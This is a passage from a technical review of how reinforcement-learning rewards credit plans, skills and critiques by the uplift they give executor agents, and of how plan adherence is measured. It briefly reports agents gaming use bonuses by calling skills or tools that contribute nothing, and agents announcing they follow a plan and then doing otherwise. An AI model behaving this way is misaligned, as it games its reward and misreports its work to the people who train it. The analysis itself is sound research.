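The score $s_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from a separate model that reads the problem and the reasoning but not the executor's answer. Han and colleagues trained this model on 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several deliberately flawed versions of it. The success rates with and without the reasoning, $\hat{p}_i$ and $\hat{p}_0$, each come from three executor runs.

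The control rate doesn't cancel here, because it is multiplied by a different quality score for each piece of reasoning. Expanding the second half of the reward gives $0.5\,s_i\,\hat{p}_i - 0.5\,s_i\,\hat{p}_0$, so the control rate acts as a penalty on quality that is larger on tasks the executor can do unaided. A higher quality score raises the reward if the uplift is positive, has no effect if it is zero and lowers the reward if it is negative.

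When the uplift is negative, the formula can give worse reasoning a higher reward. Suppose two pieces of reasoning both cut the success rate from two in three to one in three. One has a quality score of 0.9, so the second half of its reward is −0.15. The other scores 0.3 and gets −0.05. If their outcomes are the same, the worse reasoning gets the higher total reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even a gap this small can produce a full-sized update if the outcomes don't vary. Penalizing polished reasoning that misleads the executor may be justified, but the estimated uplift is often negative by chance. With three runs per condition, an artifact that raises success from 60% to 70% would appear harmful about 24% of the time.

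Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different parts of the reward and averaged the results over four sets of coding problems:

- With no training, 50.5% of the programs were correct.
- With the outcome alone, 52.3% were correct.
- With the outcome plus the quality score, but no uplift, 51.6% were correct.
- With only the product of quality and uplift, 52.7% were correct.
- With the full reward, 54.9% were correct.

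Adding a quality score without measuring uplift was worse than ignoring quality, so well-written reasoning was not enough. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting the control rate. The full method also runs the executor several times on each piece of reasoning, so its estimate of the success rate is less noisy than the outcome reward, which uses a single run. A fairer test would use the same number of runs and multiply quality by the executor's success rate with the reasoning, without subtracting a control rate.

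More runs did not consistently help. The result was 53.8% with one run per condition, 54.9% with three, and 53.2% with five. Han and colleagues suggest that heavy averaging weakens the signal that separates useful reasoning from the rest, but differences this small could also be normal variation between training runs.

The full reward beat the outcome reward for all three model families tested, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 on math. The largest gain, 4.5 points on math with Qwen2.5-7B, came from training only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights reduced the gain to 1.8 points. Late in training on code, the planner averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with the outcome reward, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

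### Comparing skills from different tasks

Uplift also corrects the library ranking described earlier, which placed a useless skill for easy tasks above a helpful one for hard tasks. The useless skill now scores zero and the helpful one scores 15 points.

*Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) uses uplift to decide which skills may enter a library. A single model writes the skills and carries out the tasks. For each task, the model makes four attempts with existing skills retrieved for it. It then writes a new skill based on those attempts and makes four more with the new skill added. The difference in average reward between the two sets estimates what the new skill contributes beyond the old ones. Training already used eight attempts per task, so the comparison needs no extra attempts, but each average is based on only four.

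The base rate doesn't cancel in this design because the model writes only one new skill at a time. There is no group of alternatives to supply a baseline, so the runs without the new skill provide it. Training makes the model more likely to write that skill when the estimate is positive and less likely when it is negative, and it weights negative estimates more heavily than positive ones.

With only four runs per side and a 60% success rate, a useless skill would look helpful 36% of the time. The program therefore averages its estimates for each skill over four related tasks. It adds the skill to the library only if this average is positive and in the top fifth, and the skill isn't too similar to one already there.

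Choosing the highest estimates also selects for luck. If the first four attempts happen to go badly, almost any skill will seem to help in the next four. The researchers found that skills written by GPT-5.4 had an average uplift close to zero on ALFWorld and the shopping simulator WebShop, with a clear gap between the top fifth and the rest. Skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern. The average is good evidence that many of the skills were useless or harmful, but the gap is weaker evidence that the top fifth were good, because ranking useless skills by noisy estimates would also produce a gap.

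With Qwen2.5-7B, the complete method succeeded on 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO without skills. Admitting new skills without checking their uplift lowered the method's success rates only to 90.6% and 75.0%, so most of its advantage over GRPO without skills doesn't depend on that check. Leaving out the uplift-based training of the skill writer lowered them slightly more, to 90.2% and 73.4%.

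### Estimating uplift without new rollouts

SkillScaffold, which Zhong and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids extra runs by reusing old ones. Here too, one model writes the skills and carries out the tasks. It first makes four attempts without a skill, then reads the records of those attempts and writes four candidate skills. The program compares how likely the model would have been to produce the recorded words and actions with each skill in its context and with no skill. It does this without testing the candidates in the environment.

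For a recorded attempt $\tau$ and a skill $s$, let $d(s,\tau)$ be the average change in log-probability per token when the skill is added. If some attempts succeeded and some failed, the estimated utility is

$$U(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{d}_{\text{success}}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{d}_{\text{failure}}(s)$$

where the bars are averages over the successful and failed attempts. A skill scores well if it makes the successful behavior more likely and the failed behavior less likely. If every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, the program uses only the average that exists. The calculation takes 20 likelihood scores per task and no new interaction with the environment.

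The program then uses the highest-scoring skill in four fresh attempts, but only if its estimated utility is above zero. In a test on separate rollouts, the model succeeded 61.8% of the time with no skill, 60.1% with a random candidate and 63.0% when it always received the highest-scoring one. When it received that skill only if the estimate was positive, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, so most of the benefit came from sometimes using no skill.

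The no-skill comparison affects this decision but mostly doesn't affect how the skill writer is trained. All four candidates are scored on the same recorded attempts, so the likelihood without a skill is the same for each, and subtracting the group baseline removes it. The researchers' WebShop variant is an exception because it sets negative utilities to zero before GRPO compares the candidates.

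A likelihood is only a proxy for uplift. A skill that restated the actions of a successful attempt would make that attempt more likely without necessarily helping in a new one. When every attempt has failed, anything that changes the model's behavior can score well, including bad advice. Zhong and colleagues prove that a selected skill won't lower success on average, but only if its utility tracks the true gain closely enough and the threshold is high enough to cover the remaining error, and they set the threshold to zero in their experiments.

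On tasks where all four initial attempts failed, the success rate was 21.1 points higher in the fresh attempts. Part of this increase is chance. A task with a 20% success rate fails four times in a row 41% of the time, and would still succeed 20% of the time in the next four attempts without any skill. The ablations are stronger evidence. On ALFWorld, the full method reached 94.8%, plain GRPO 85.6%, and a version that always used the highest-scoring skill 85.8%. With randomly chosen skills, the result was 79.9%, lower than with no skills.

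### What to compare with

The right control depends on what the developer wants to know. Running the executor with nothing in place of the artifact measures the net effect of using it, including any harm from a longer prompt. EAGLET and TraceLift both use this comparison, which suits deciding whether to use an artifact at all.

Comparing runs with and without the artifact doesn't show whether the artifact's content caused the effect. TraceLift's control leaves out the reasoning field, so its estimate combines the effect of good reasoning with the effect of having any text in that field. If any relevant-sounding text made the executor more careful, even reasoning with no useful content would get a positive uplift. A control with neutral text of equal length, such as a task description that gives no guidance, would separate the two effects. None of the five methods uses such a control in its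 reward, so the size of the effect of having any text is unknown.

For critiques, the control run also needs the same opportunity to revise. Comparing the revised draft with the first draft would credit the critic with improvements that the executor makes without feedback. Those improvements were about a third of the gain in the WritingBench experiment described earlier.

Comparing an edited skill with its old version, as Skill-α does, measures the edit but not the skill as a whole. Suppose an executor succeeds 60% of the time with no skill, and a bad skill lowers this to 40%. An edit that raises it to 55% is an improvement and is rewarded 33% of the time (0.6 × 0.55), although deleting the skill would be better. A series of successful edits can therefore produce a skill that isn't worth using. In tests by Shen and colleagues, finished skills raised GPT-4o's average on BFCL, a set of tool-use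 tasks absent from training, by only 1.0 point over no skill. On one of the four CL-Bench categories, GPT-4o did worse with the skills (20.9%) than without them (21.8%). A final comparison with no skill would reveal such cases.

Zhang and colleagues keep the retrieved skills in both sets of runs, so they measure what a new skill adds to that selection. A skill that duplicates a retrieved one will score near zero even if it would be useful alone. The low score is right for a library with limited space, but it may not hold when the program retrieves different skills.

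### When the executor learns too

With a frozen executor, uplift can rise only if the artifact gets better. If the executor is also learning, uplift can also rise because the executor gets worse at working without the artifact. Suppose an executor succeeds 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a skill. If training lowers the success rate alone to 50% and leaves the rate with the skill at 70%, the measured uplift doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points without any improvement in performance.

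An executor can come to rely on skills even if training never rewards it for failing without them. If it always trains with skills in its context, it gets no direct practice working without them. Zhong and colleagues tested Evolving-RL, another method in which a model learns from skills based on its own experience, with Qwen3-8B on WebShop. The trained model succeeded 41.8% of the time with skills and 27.7% without, an apparent uplift of 14.1 points. But a model trained with ordinary GRPO and no skills reached 36.5%, so the whole approach improved on ordinary training by only 5.3 points.

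Unaided performance probably still improved during training, though less than it would have with ordinary GRPO, since the same model succeeded 16.1% of the time with simple prompting before any training. The pattern varies between tasks. On ALFWorld, the Evolving-RL model did slightly better without skills (77.0%) than with them (74.8%), but both results were below GRPO's 85.6%.

SkillScaffold limits the problem by training the executor on groups of eight attempts, at least four of which are made without a skill. The environment rewards these attempts too, which directly trains the model to succeed without help. At the end of training, the researchers remove all skills. The resulting model succeeded on 45.1% of WebShop tasks, more than Evolving-RL achieved with skills. Zhang and colleagues' method offers less protection because its control runs still contain previously retrieved skills. The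 executor could come to rely on those skills without any change in the measured contribution of new ones.

Zhong and colleagues' results also fit the earlier point that uplift can shrink as an executor learns to do without an artifact. They grouped tasks by how many of four unaided attempts succeeded. On average, skills helped on tasks where only a minority of attempts succeeded and hurt on tasks where most or all did.

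The researchers also followed tasks on which skills had helped early in training. By a later checkpoint, the model's success rate on these tasks without skills had risen by 16.6 to 65.0 points, depending on the benchmark. They interpret this as the model absorbing the content of the skills. Ordinary practice would also have raised the success rate, and they did not report how much a model trained without skills improved on the same tasks.

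The difference between success rates with and without the artifact can grow because the artifacts get better or because the executor gets worse at working without them. A developer can tell which is happening by tracking the two rates separately. Comparing the executor's unaided success rate with that of an executor trained for the same number of steps without artifacts would show how much training with artifacts had reduced its unaided ability.

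## What it means for an agent to have followed an artifact

Uplift measures how much an artifact changes the executor's results, but not what the executor did with it. A plan can raise the success rate even when the executor follows little of it, and an executor can carry out every step of a plan that does not change its results. A reward that depends on use therefore needs a definition of use. The table lists the candidate definitions from weakest to strongest, with examples from the mug task.

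| Notion of use | How to measure it | A case that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Log of what the executor could open | The plan is in a folder that the executor never opens |
| Retrieved | Log of file reads and searches | The executor opens the plan and never refers to it |
| Cited or called | String match for text, function-call log for programs | The executor announces that it will follow the plan to the kitchen, then goes to the bedroom |
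| Matched by the actions | Matching rules or a model judge | The executor goes to the kitchen, where it would have gone anyway |
| Changed the actions | Repeated runs with and without the plan | The plan changes the order in which the executor searches the rooms, but it succeeds equally often |
| Changed the outcome | Success rates with and without the plan | – |

Zhang (2026) draws similar distinctions in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools, and points out that an artifact can skip levels. The names and descriptions of skills in a prompt can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never opens a skill. An executor can also act on a plan without citing it.

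The log of one run can show whether the executor opened, cited or matched an artifact, but we also need runs without the artifact to find out whether it changed anything.

### Whether the executor opened it

Agents usually see only a skill's name and a short description before deciding whether to open the file. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) reports that agents opened the file in about 48% of cases, based on 100 random tasks per agent. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill, in two harnesses (the programs that manage an agent's context and tools). GPT-5.5 opened the skill in about 97% of runs in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, so a low rate can reflect the harness as much as the skill.

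A single log records only one run, so it can't establish how often an agent opens a skill. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 20,400 trials, designed to estimate that rate by repeating identical runs. In its reference setup, the agent must open each skill in 60 out of 60 trials before the main tests begin, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. Lower rates compound when a task needs several skills. If an agent opens each of four required skills with an independent probability of 60%, it will open all four only 13% of the time.

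### Whether the actions match

An executor that opens an artifact may still ignore it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) labeled 10.0% of runs with skills as cases where the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. It gave the same label to 0.8% of runs without skills, so a few of the labels are probably wrong.

The most detailed measure of matching comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. They analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, SWE-agent, with four models and eight versions of a plan for fixing bugs in real software. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. A program labels each action with its phase and computes three scores:

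- coverage, the share of planned phases that appear in the run
- order, the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number planned
- fidelity, which falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. If an agent finds the code, patches it and submits without reproducing the bug or validating the patch, it gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its overall score is 0.63, although it skipped half the plan. The scores also track only phases, so they show whether the agent edited the code but not whether it made the edit that a more specific plan had called for.

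Han and colleagues' Skill-Use benchmark uses a checklist for each task and gives separate scores for carrying out the prescribed steps and avoiding forbidden ones. Even in runs where the agent opened the skill, no model averaged more than 0.64 out of 1 on the prescribed steps.

### Hard cases

An executor can score perfectly on adherence to a plan even if it would have taken the same steps without it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the model Devstral-small still worked through the four standard phases in most runs, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. A match with the standard plan is therefore weaker evidence of the plan's influence on Devstral-small than on the DeepSeek models.

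Skill-Use tried to avoid this problem by dropping any requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill, but the problem remained. In Claude Code, four of the eight models opened the skill in fewer than half of their runs. Their average scores imply that runs that never opened the skill still met 37% to 38% of the prescribed requirements, compared with 58% to 64% for runs that did. The agents chose which skills to open, so the two sets of tasks may differ, but more than half of the apparent adherence seems to require no reading of the skill. An adherence score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of runs that lacked the artifact.

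Warnings are harder still, because an agent can use one correctly and still act as it would have without it. If a note says not to use a chipped mug, the executor may check the mug, find it intact and use it as planned. The warning helps only in the occasional run where the mug is chipped, so measuring its value requires comparing many runs. Agents can also obey most prohibitions without reading them. In the same four sets of Skill-Use runs, agents that never opened the skill avoided 60% to 64% of the forbidden operations, and agents that opened it avoided 46% to 70%.

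Departing from a bad plan can be good judgment. When Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. Its low adherence score is accurate and rightly suggests that the plan's ordering deserves no credit for a success, but the score shouldn't count against the executor. The standard plan sometimes did harm too. Agents that followed it wrote faulty tests to reproduce the bug, then kept revising their patches to pass those tests. Without the plan, the same models skipped the tests and fixed the bug.

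Other agents follow a plan's aim but not its steps. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and the description probably already gave the bug's location. A run that skips only this phase scores 0.83 for compliance, but a judge who asked whether the agent had achieved the purpose of each phase might give it full marks. The right standard depends on what the artifact contributes. If a plan is valuable because it identifies what to find out before editing, the judge should check whether the agent achieved its aim, but should check the steps if the plan supplies a procedure that works only in one order.

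An executor may also say that it is following a plan and then do something else. One test is to change the text and see whether the actions change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this with an agent's own reasoning, replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from there. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models a plausible but wrong rationale for choosing between two actions in the household simulator ALFWorld. The original model chose the wrong action 81.75% of the time, and a version trained to compare good and bad actions did so 28.25% of the time. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) swapped in reasoning from a different decision and found that it had less influence when the model already strongly preferred an action.

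The same swap would work with a plan or a critique. But it measures how much the artifact influences the model, not whether the model uses it well. The model that followed the wrong rationale four times out of five was easy to influence and usually wrong.

### Whether it changed anything

The plan in *From Plan to Action* changed what agents did. When it lacked only the instruction to reproduce the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug less consistently than with no plan, and their success rates fell notably.

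A change in actions doesn't always change the outcome. When the plan moved patching earlier, DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, and it resolved 196 issues, compared with 191 under the standard plan. After adjustment for random variation between runs, the success rates were 38.0% and 38.3%.

Removing a plan can also change the outcome when the agent follows it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models did, yet its success rate fell substantially without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan focused the model's reasoning even when the model didn't carry it out. Malformed tool calls may explain part of the drop, since they were a frequent cause of this model's failures under several other changes to the plan.

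Comparing the tasks where an agent used an artifact with those where it didn't can misstate the artifact's effect, because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) ran 17 models on each task with and without a skill library. On a sample of 80 short Python problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 31.6 points more accurate on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than on those where it didn't, but it had retrieved skills mostly on easier tasks. On the tasks where it retrieved one, it was 9.1 points less accurate than when it ran them without the library. Two further samples also showed drops, of 15.4 and 23.1 points, though each of these drops could come from as few as 11 to 13 tasks.

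Pairing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty but not all selection effects. Zhang's review of skill evaluations gives the example of a useless skill and an agent that succeeds half the time. If the agent happens to retrieve the skill in exactly the runs that succeed, those runs have a 100% success rate, compared with 50% for independent runs without the skill, so the skill seems to add 50 percentage points. This happens because the agent decides whether to retrieve the skill during the run, and that decision depends on how the run is going. To isolate the effect of opening a skill, an experimenter has to control that decision by loading the skill in some runs and withholding it in others, all from the same starting state.

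### How often agents carry out their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) separates adherence to a plan from the plan's quality and from task success. In its experiments, a model writes a plan, then acts step by step with that plan in its prompt. The experiments cover three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on ALFWorld, two web benchmarks and software repair.

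A model judge scores plan quality from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. In a separate call, the judge scores adherence from the plan and the record of the run. It is instructed to divide the plan into steps, look for concrete evidence that the agent completed each one, and ignore whether the plan was good. It must not assume that a step took place because the task succeeded. Extra actions don't lower the score, and if the agent formally revises its plan, the judge uses the revised version. No model judges its own runs.

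A third measure uses matching rules instead of a judge. It counts a plan as preserved only if every checkable step has a matching action in the planned order. By this measure, agents preserved their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, software repair and the web benchmark Mind2Web, and in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena, the other web benchmark. The paper's abstract gives 22% to 45% for the first three, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repair.

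Agents preserved longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because every step must match for a plan to pass. But if each step had an 83% chance of a match, about 43% of plans with four or five steps and 30% of those with six or seven would pass, which is a smaller drop than the one observed.

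The researchers also built executors that enforce a plan's structure. The simplest carries out a list of steps without ever changing it. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld.

| Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% |

Putting the plan in the prompt added at most four points. Enforcing it helped Gemma a great deal but Qwen very little. The enforcing executor also prompts the model differently, so better adherence may not be the only cause. Other executors, which split tasks into subgoals or try several plans, reached success rates as high as 91.8%, partly by using more computation.

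Plan quality correlated weakly with success on individual ALFWorld tasks, with coefficients from −0.06 to 0.18. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which left little variation to measure, but the result still shows that a judge's approval of a plan is a poor predictor of whether the agent will succeed.

### Executability

A sound plan can still be too vague or too difficult for a particular executor. *EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, April 2026) defines executability as the probability that the executor can faithfully follow a strategy. Its method, ExecTune, trains a small guide model to write strategies with high executability for a frozen commercial model.

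In their mathematics, $q(x,z)$ is the probability of a "good execution" of strategy $z$ on task $x$, and the guide's executability is the average over the strategies it writes:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[q(x,z)\big]$$

They prove that as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the guided executor's results approach those of a stronger teacher model, assuming that every good execution behaves exactly as the teacher would. But in practice, an execution counts as good if it passes the tests or gets the right answer. So $q$ is the success rate with the artifact, and on tasks with a single right-or-wrong answer, $\alpha$ is the system's overall success rate. A strategy that the executor always follows with 80% success has the same $q$ as one that it always ignores while succeeding 80% of the time on its own.

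Training begins with strategies from a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default. The executor tries each one, the strong model revises those that fail, and the guide learns to imitate those that lead to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards success, adds a judge's score for the strategy, and penalizes the guide if the executor does worse than it would alone.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 70.89% alone and 93.56% with strategies from the trained guide, Qwen3-1.7B. An untrained guide raised its score to 73.46%, and a guide trained with the Advisor Models method raised it to 84.61%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the guide had not trained on, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 73.17% to 91.46%.

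These large uplifts clearly show that the strategies changed outcomes, but they don't show that the executor followed them faithfully. In the evaluation prompt, the executor was told to consider the strategy if it seemed helpful, but was free to take its own approach. A direct test of executability would score adherence separately from success, as Oota and colleagues do.

### How reliable adherence judges are

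People agree closely on which phase a single action belongs to. In *From Plan to Action*, two authors labeled 320 actions by phase without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the two authors and the program was 0.99 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

People often disagree about whether a whole run followed a plan. Oota and colleagues asked two people whether the agent had preserved its plan in 100 ALFWorld runs. They gave the same answer 71% of the time, but about 55% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.35. If both people were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 82% of the time. The matching rules agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The comparison did not test the model judge that scored adherence.

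*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports the most closely related check of a model judge. Its authors agreed with the judge in 41 of 50 cases (82%) on whether a step had achieved its intended result. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) compared human scores with the average of three model judges, but the scores were for the quality of the final plan. The human and model scores matched exactly in at least 60% of cases on six of eight criteria. Neither study establishes how well a model judge can tell whether an agent followed a long plan.

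Whether an agent counts as having followed its plan also depends on the judge's instructions. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) asked GPT-5 mini a single yes-or-no question about whether the agent had completed its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), whose scale Oota and colleagues adapted, tells the judge to go step by step and count every omitted sub-task as a failure of adherence, whatever its effect on the result. An agent that skipped one unnecessary step could pass the first test and fail the second.

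In training, a judge's consistent errors would do more harm than its random ones, as with outcome rewards. A judge that gave successful runs the benefit of the doubt would credit artifacts for lucky successes. Oota and colleagues' instructions guard against this, and Cho and Park went further by hiding from their judge, GPT-5.5, whether each answer was correct. This only partly helps, because a capable judge can often work out from the answer whether the run succeeded.

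## Paying only when the artifact was used

A use gate makes the generator's reward or training update depend on whether the executor used the artifact. If a household agent ignores a plan and finishes the task anyway, the plan gets a smaller reward, no reward or no update. A gate can often work from the log of a single rollout, without the control runs needed to measure uplift. Subtracting a shared control rate cancels out when artifacts in a group are compared, but a gate can still change the comparison because the executor may use some artifacts and ignore others.

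### Three gates on one group of rollouts

A gate can add a bonus when the executor succeeds with the artifact, multiply the reward by a score for use, or mask the update so that unused artifacts don't affect training. Suppose a generator writes four plans for the mug task. The executor follows two and ignores two, succeeding once and failing once in each pair. The table shows each plan's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

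| Rule | Followed, succeeded | Ignored, succeeded | Followed, failed | Ignored, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bonus of 1 for success with use | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Outcome multiplied by use | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mask | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the bonus, the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. When the executor succeeds, a plan it followed gets five times the advantage of one it ignored, but the ignored plan still becomes more likely. A failure earns 0 whether or not the executor followed the plan.

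Multiplication gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the ignored plan becomes less likely even though the executor succeeded. But the three plans with zero reward all get the same advantage, so a plan that misled the executor is penalized no more than one the executor never followed.

The mask keeps the outcome advantages for the two plans the executor followed and drops the other two from the update. Ignored plans are therefore neither reinforced nor discouraged, and the generator learns only from the contrast between the followed plans. The drawback is that half of the rollouts in this group go unused, and the generator gets no direct training signal to write plans that executors will follow.

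The gates also differ when the executor ignores all four plans. The bonus rule then becomes the plain outcome reward, so lucky successes get full credit again, while multiplication and the mask produce no update.

All three gates require success as well as use. A bonus of 1 for use alone would give rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so following a plan and failing would get the same reward as succeeding without one. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested a similar bonus, given for calling tools whatever the result, on agents that can operate a computer through the screen or through software tools. The bonus raised tool adoption on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, but it brought no lasting success on any of the 48 held-out tasks that the agent had failed before. Almost all the calls ran without errors, yet none of the 23 calls to a find-and-replace tool did what the task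 required.

### A bonus for success with use

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SAGE, which gives a bonus when the agent succeeds at a task and used a skill along the way. SAGE trains one model, Qwen2.5-32B, to both write and use skills, so the executor isn't frozen. The skills are Python functions, and the agent saves each one that runs without error.

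The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Spotify and Venmo. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three, with similar instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the first task is to message the user's parents and siblings who have no Venmo account, and the second is to message siblings and roommates. The trained agent wrote five functions during the first task, for steps such as logging in and finding contacts by relationship, and called all five in the second.

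During training, the agent attempts two tasks from the same scenario in a row. It starts the first with an empty library, and its new skills are available in the second. Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the completion rates of the two tasks, from 0 to 1, and let $U$ be 1 if the second attempt uses a skill from the first and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\;\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\;U$$

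$$R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\;U$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If both tasks succeed and the second uses a skill from the first, each attempt earns 2. If both succeed without reuse, each earns 1. The program runs eight such chains for each pair of tasks and subtracts the mean separately for the first and second attempts, without dividing by the standard deviation.

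The two formulas gate the reward differently. Suppose the first task succeeds in each of four chains, and the second task covers the four cases in the table, one per chain. The second attempts earn 2, 1, 0 and 0, as with the bonus above. The first attempts earn 2, 1, 1 and 1, which gives advantages of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, the same as with multiplication. The attempt that wrote the skill therefore loses no more when the skill leads to a failure than when the agent never calls it.

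Wang and colleagues compared this reward with the outcome alone and with a bonus of 1 for completing both tasks, whether or not the agent reused a skill. The table shows the share of test tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed all three tasks.

| Reward | Tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 69.8% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for completing both tasks | 67.9% | 56.6% |
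| SAGE's bonus, which also requires reuse | 72.0% | 60.7% |

SAGE scores 5.3 points higher than the outcome reward, a difference of about three of the 56 test scenarios. Each result averages three evaluations of one trained model, and another training run could give a different gap.

The bonus for completing both tasks did not depend on whether the agent used a skill, and agents trained with it used skills even less than those trained on the outcome alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training, the agent often completed both tasks without reusing any skills, and the bonus reinforced that behavior.

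SAGE's bonus made the agent write and reuse more skills. But when agents used a skill, they completed the task about as often under all three rewards. Each agent decided when to use a skill, so the tasks where they used one may not have been equally hard across the three rewards. Still, the bonus seems to have mainly taught the agent to use skills more often, and there is little sign that it made the skills better.

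SAGE's check for use is also easy to pass, because a skill can run without contributing anything. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) describes an agent that called a heating skill when the task was only to place a tomato on the microwave. That agent had trained with a reward of 10 for success and a bonus of 1 whenever a skill ran without error, and its use of skills never settled into a consistent pattern. Requiring success wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the agent still completed the task. DeepEyes, a method for training models to use image tools, has an even looser check. According to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it gives its bonus when the answer is right and the model has called any tool.

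### What remained when the skills were gone

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained agent with an empty library. Task completion fell only from 72.0% to 71.4%, about one task out of 168. Scenario completion fell much further, from 60.7% to 54.8%.

The number of successes hardly changed, but with skills, more of them fell in the same scenarios. One likely reason is that a function that works on one task in a scenario also works on the others, while an agent that starts afresh can make a new mistake on any of the three tasks. Skills also cut the average number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1 and the text the agent generated by about a quarter.

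The bonus was therefore a poor measure of how much skills raised task completion. It added a full point whenever the agent used a skill and succeeded, yet the agent completed almost as many tasks without any skills. Skills may still have caused the agent to complete some tasks and fail others.

Training made skills less harmful. Before training, the agent completed 30.7% of tasks with skills and 34.7% without them. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to poor use of the skills.

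Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, which studied models learning to crop and zoom in on images. They tested each model with and without the tool throughout training, and most of the improvement also appeared without it. Training mainly reduced errors caused by having the tool. It made limited progress in teaching models to use the tool to correct answers they got wrong without it.

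SAGE's skill results also depend on the agent getting the right skills. The main test used AppWorld's scenario labels to give the agent skills from the same scenario as its task. When the agent searched the library for skills whose descriptions resembled the task, scenario completion fell to 56.0%. Matching tasks by the wording of their instructions worked better, at 60.1%, because tasks in the same AppWorld scenario are worded almost identically.

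Training on chains of three tasks instead of two lowered scenario completion to 54.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first attempt wrote most of the useful skills and so received most of the rewards for writing them. Later attempts also started with increasingly different libraries, which made comparisons within a group noisier.

### Multiplying improvement by adherence

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, released in May 2026, combine a use gate with a control run. They train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write and maintain skills for a frozen coding agent, and they note that the agent may succeed without following a skill. The reward for a skill is

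$$R = \lambda\,R_Q + R_A\,R_E$$

$R_Q$ is a model judge's score for the quality of the skill, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $R_E$ is the result of one run with the skill minus the average result of several runs without it. $R_A$ is an adherence score from 0 to 1. A judge sets it by checking whether the situation in the run matched the one the skill was written for and whether the agent followed the skill's procedure or constraints.

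Multiplying an ordinary outcome reward by adherence penalizes an ignored artifact, because zero is the worst possible score. A difference can be negative, so multiplying it by zero gives a neutral score instead. For example, if the agent succeeds half the time without a skill, $R_A R_E$ is 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0 in the four cases of the earlier table, the same as the mask's advantages.

This match depends on the control rate. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time without a skill, the values are 0.2, 0, −0.8 and 0. Their mean is −0.15, so both ignored skills get a positive advantage of 0.15.

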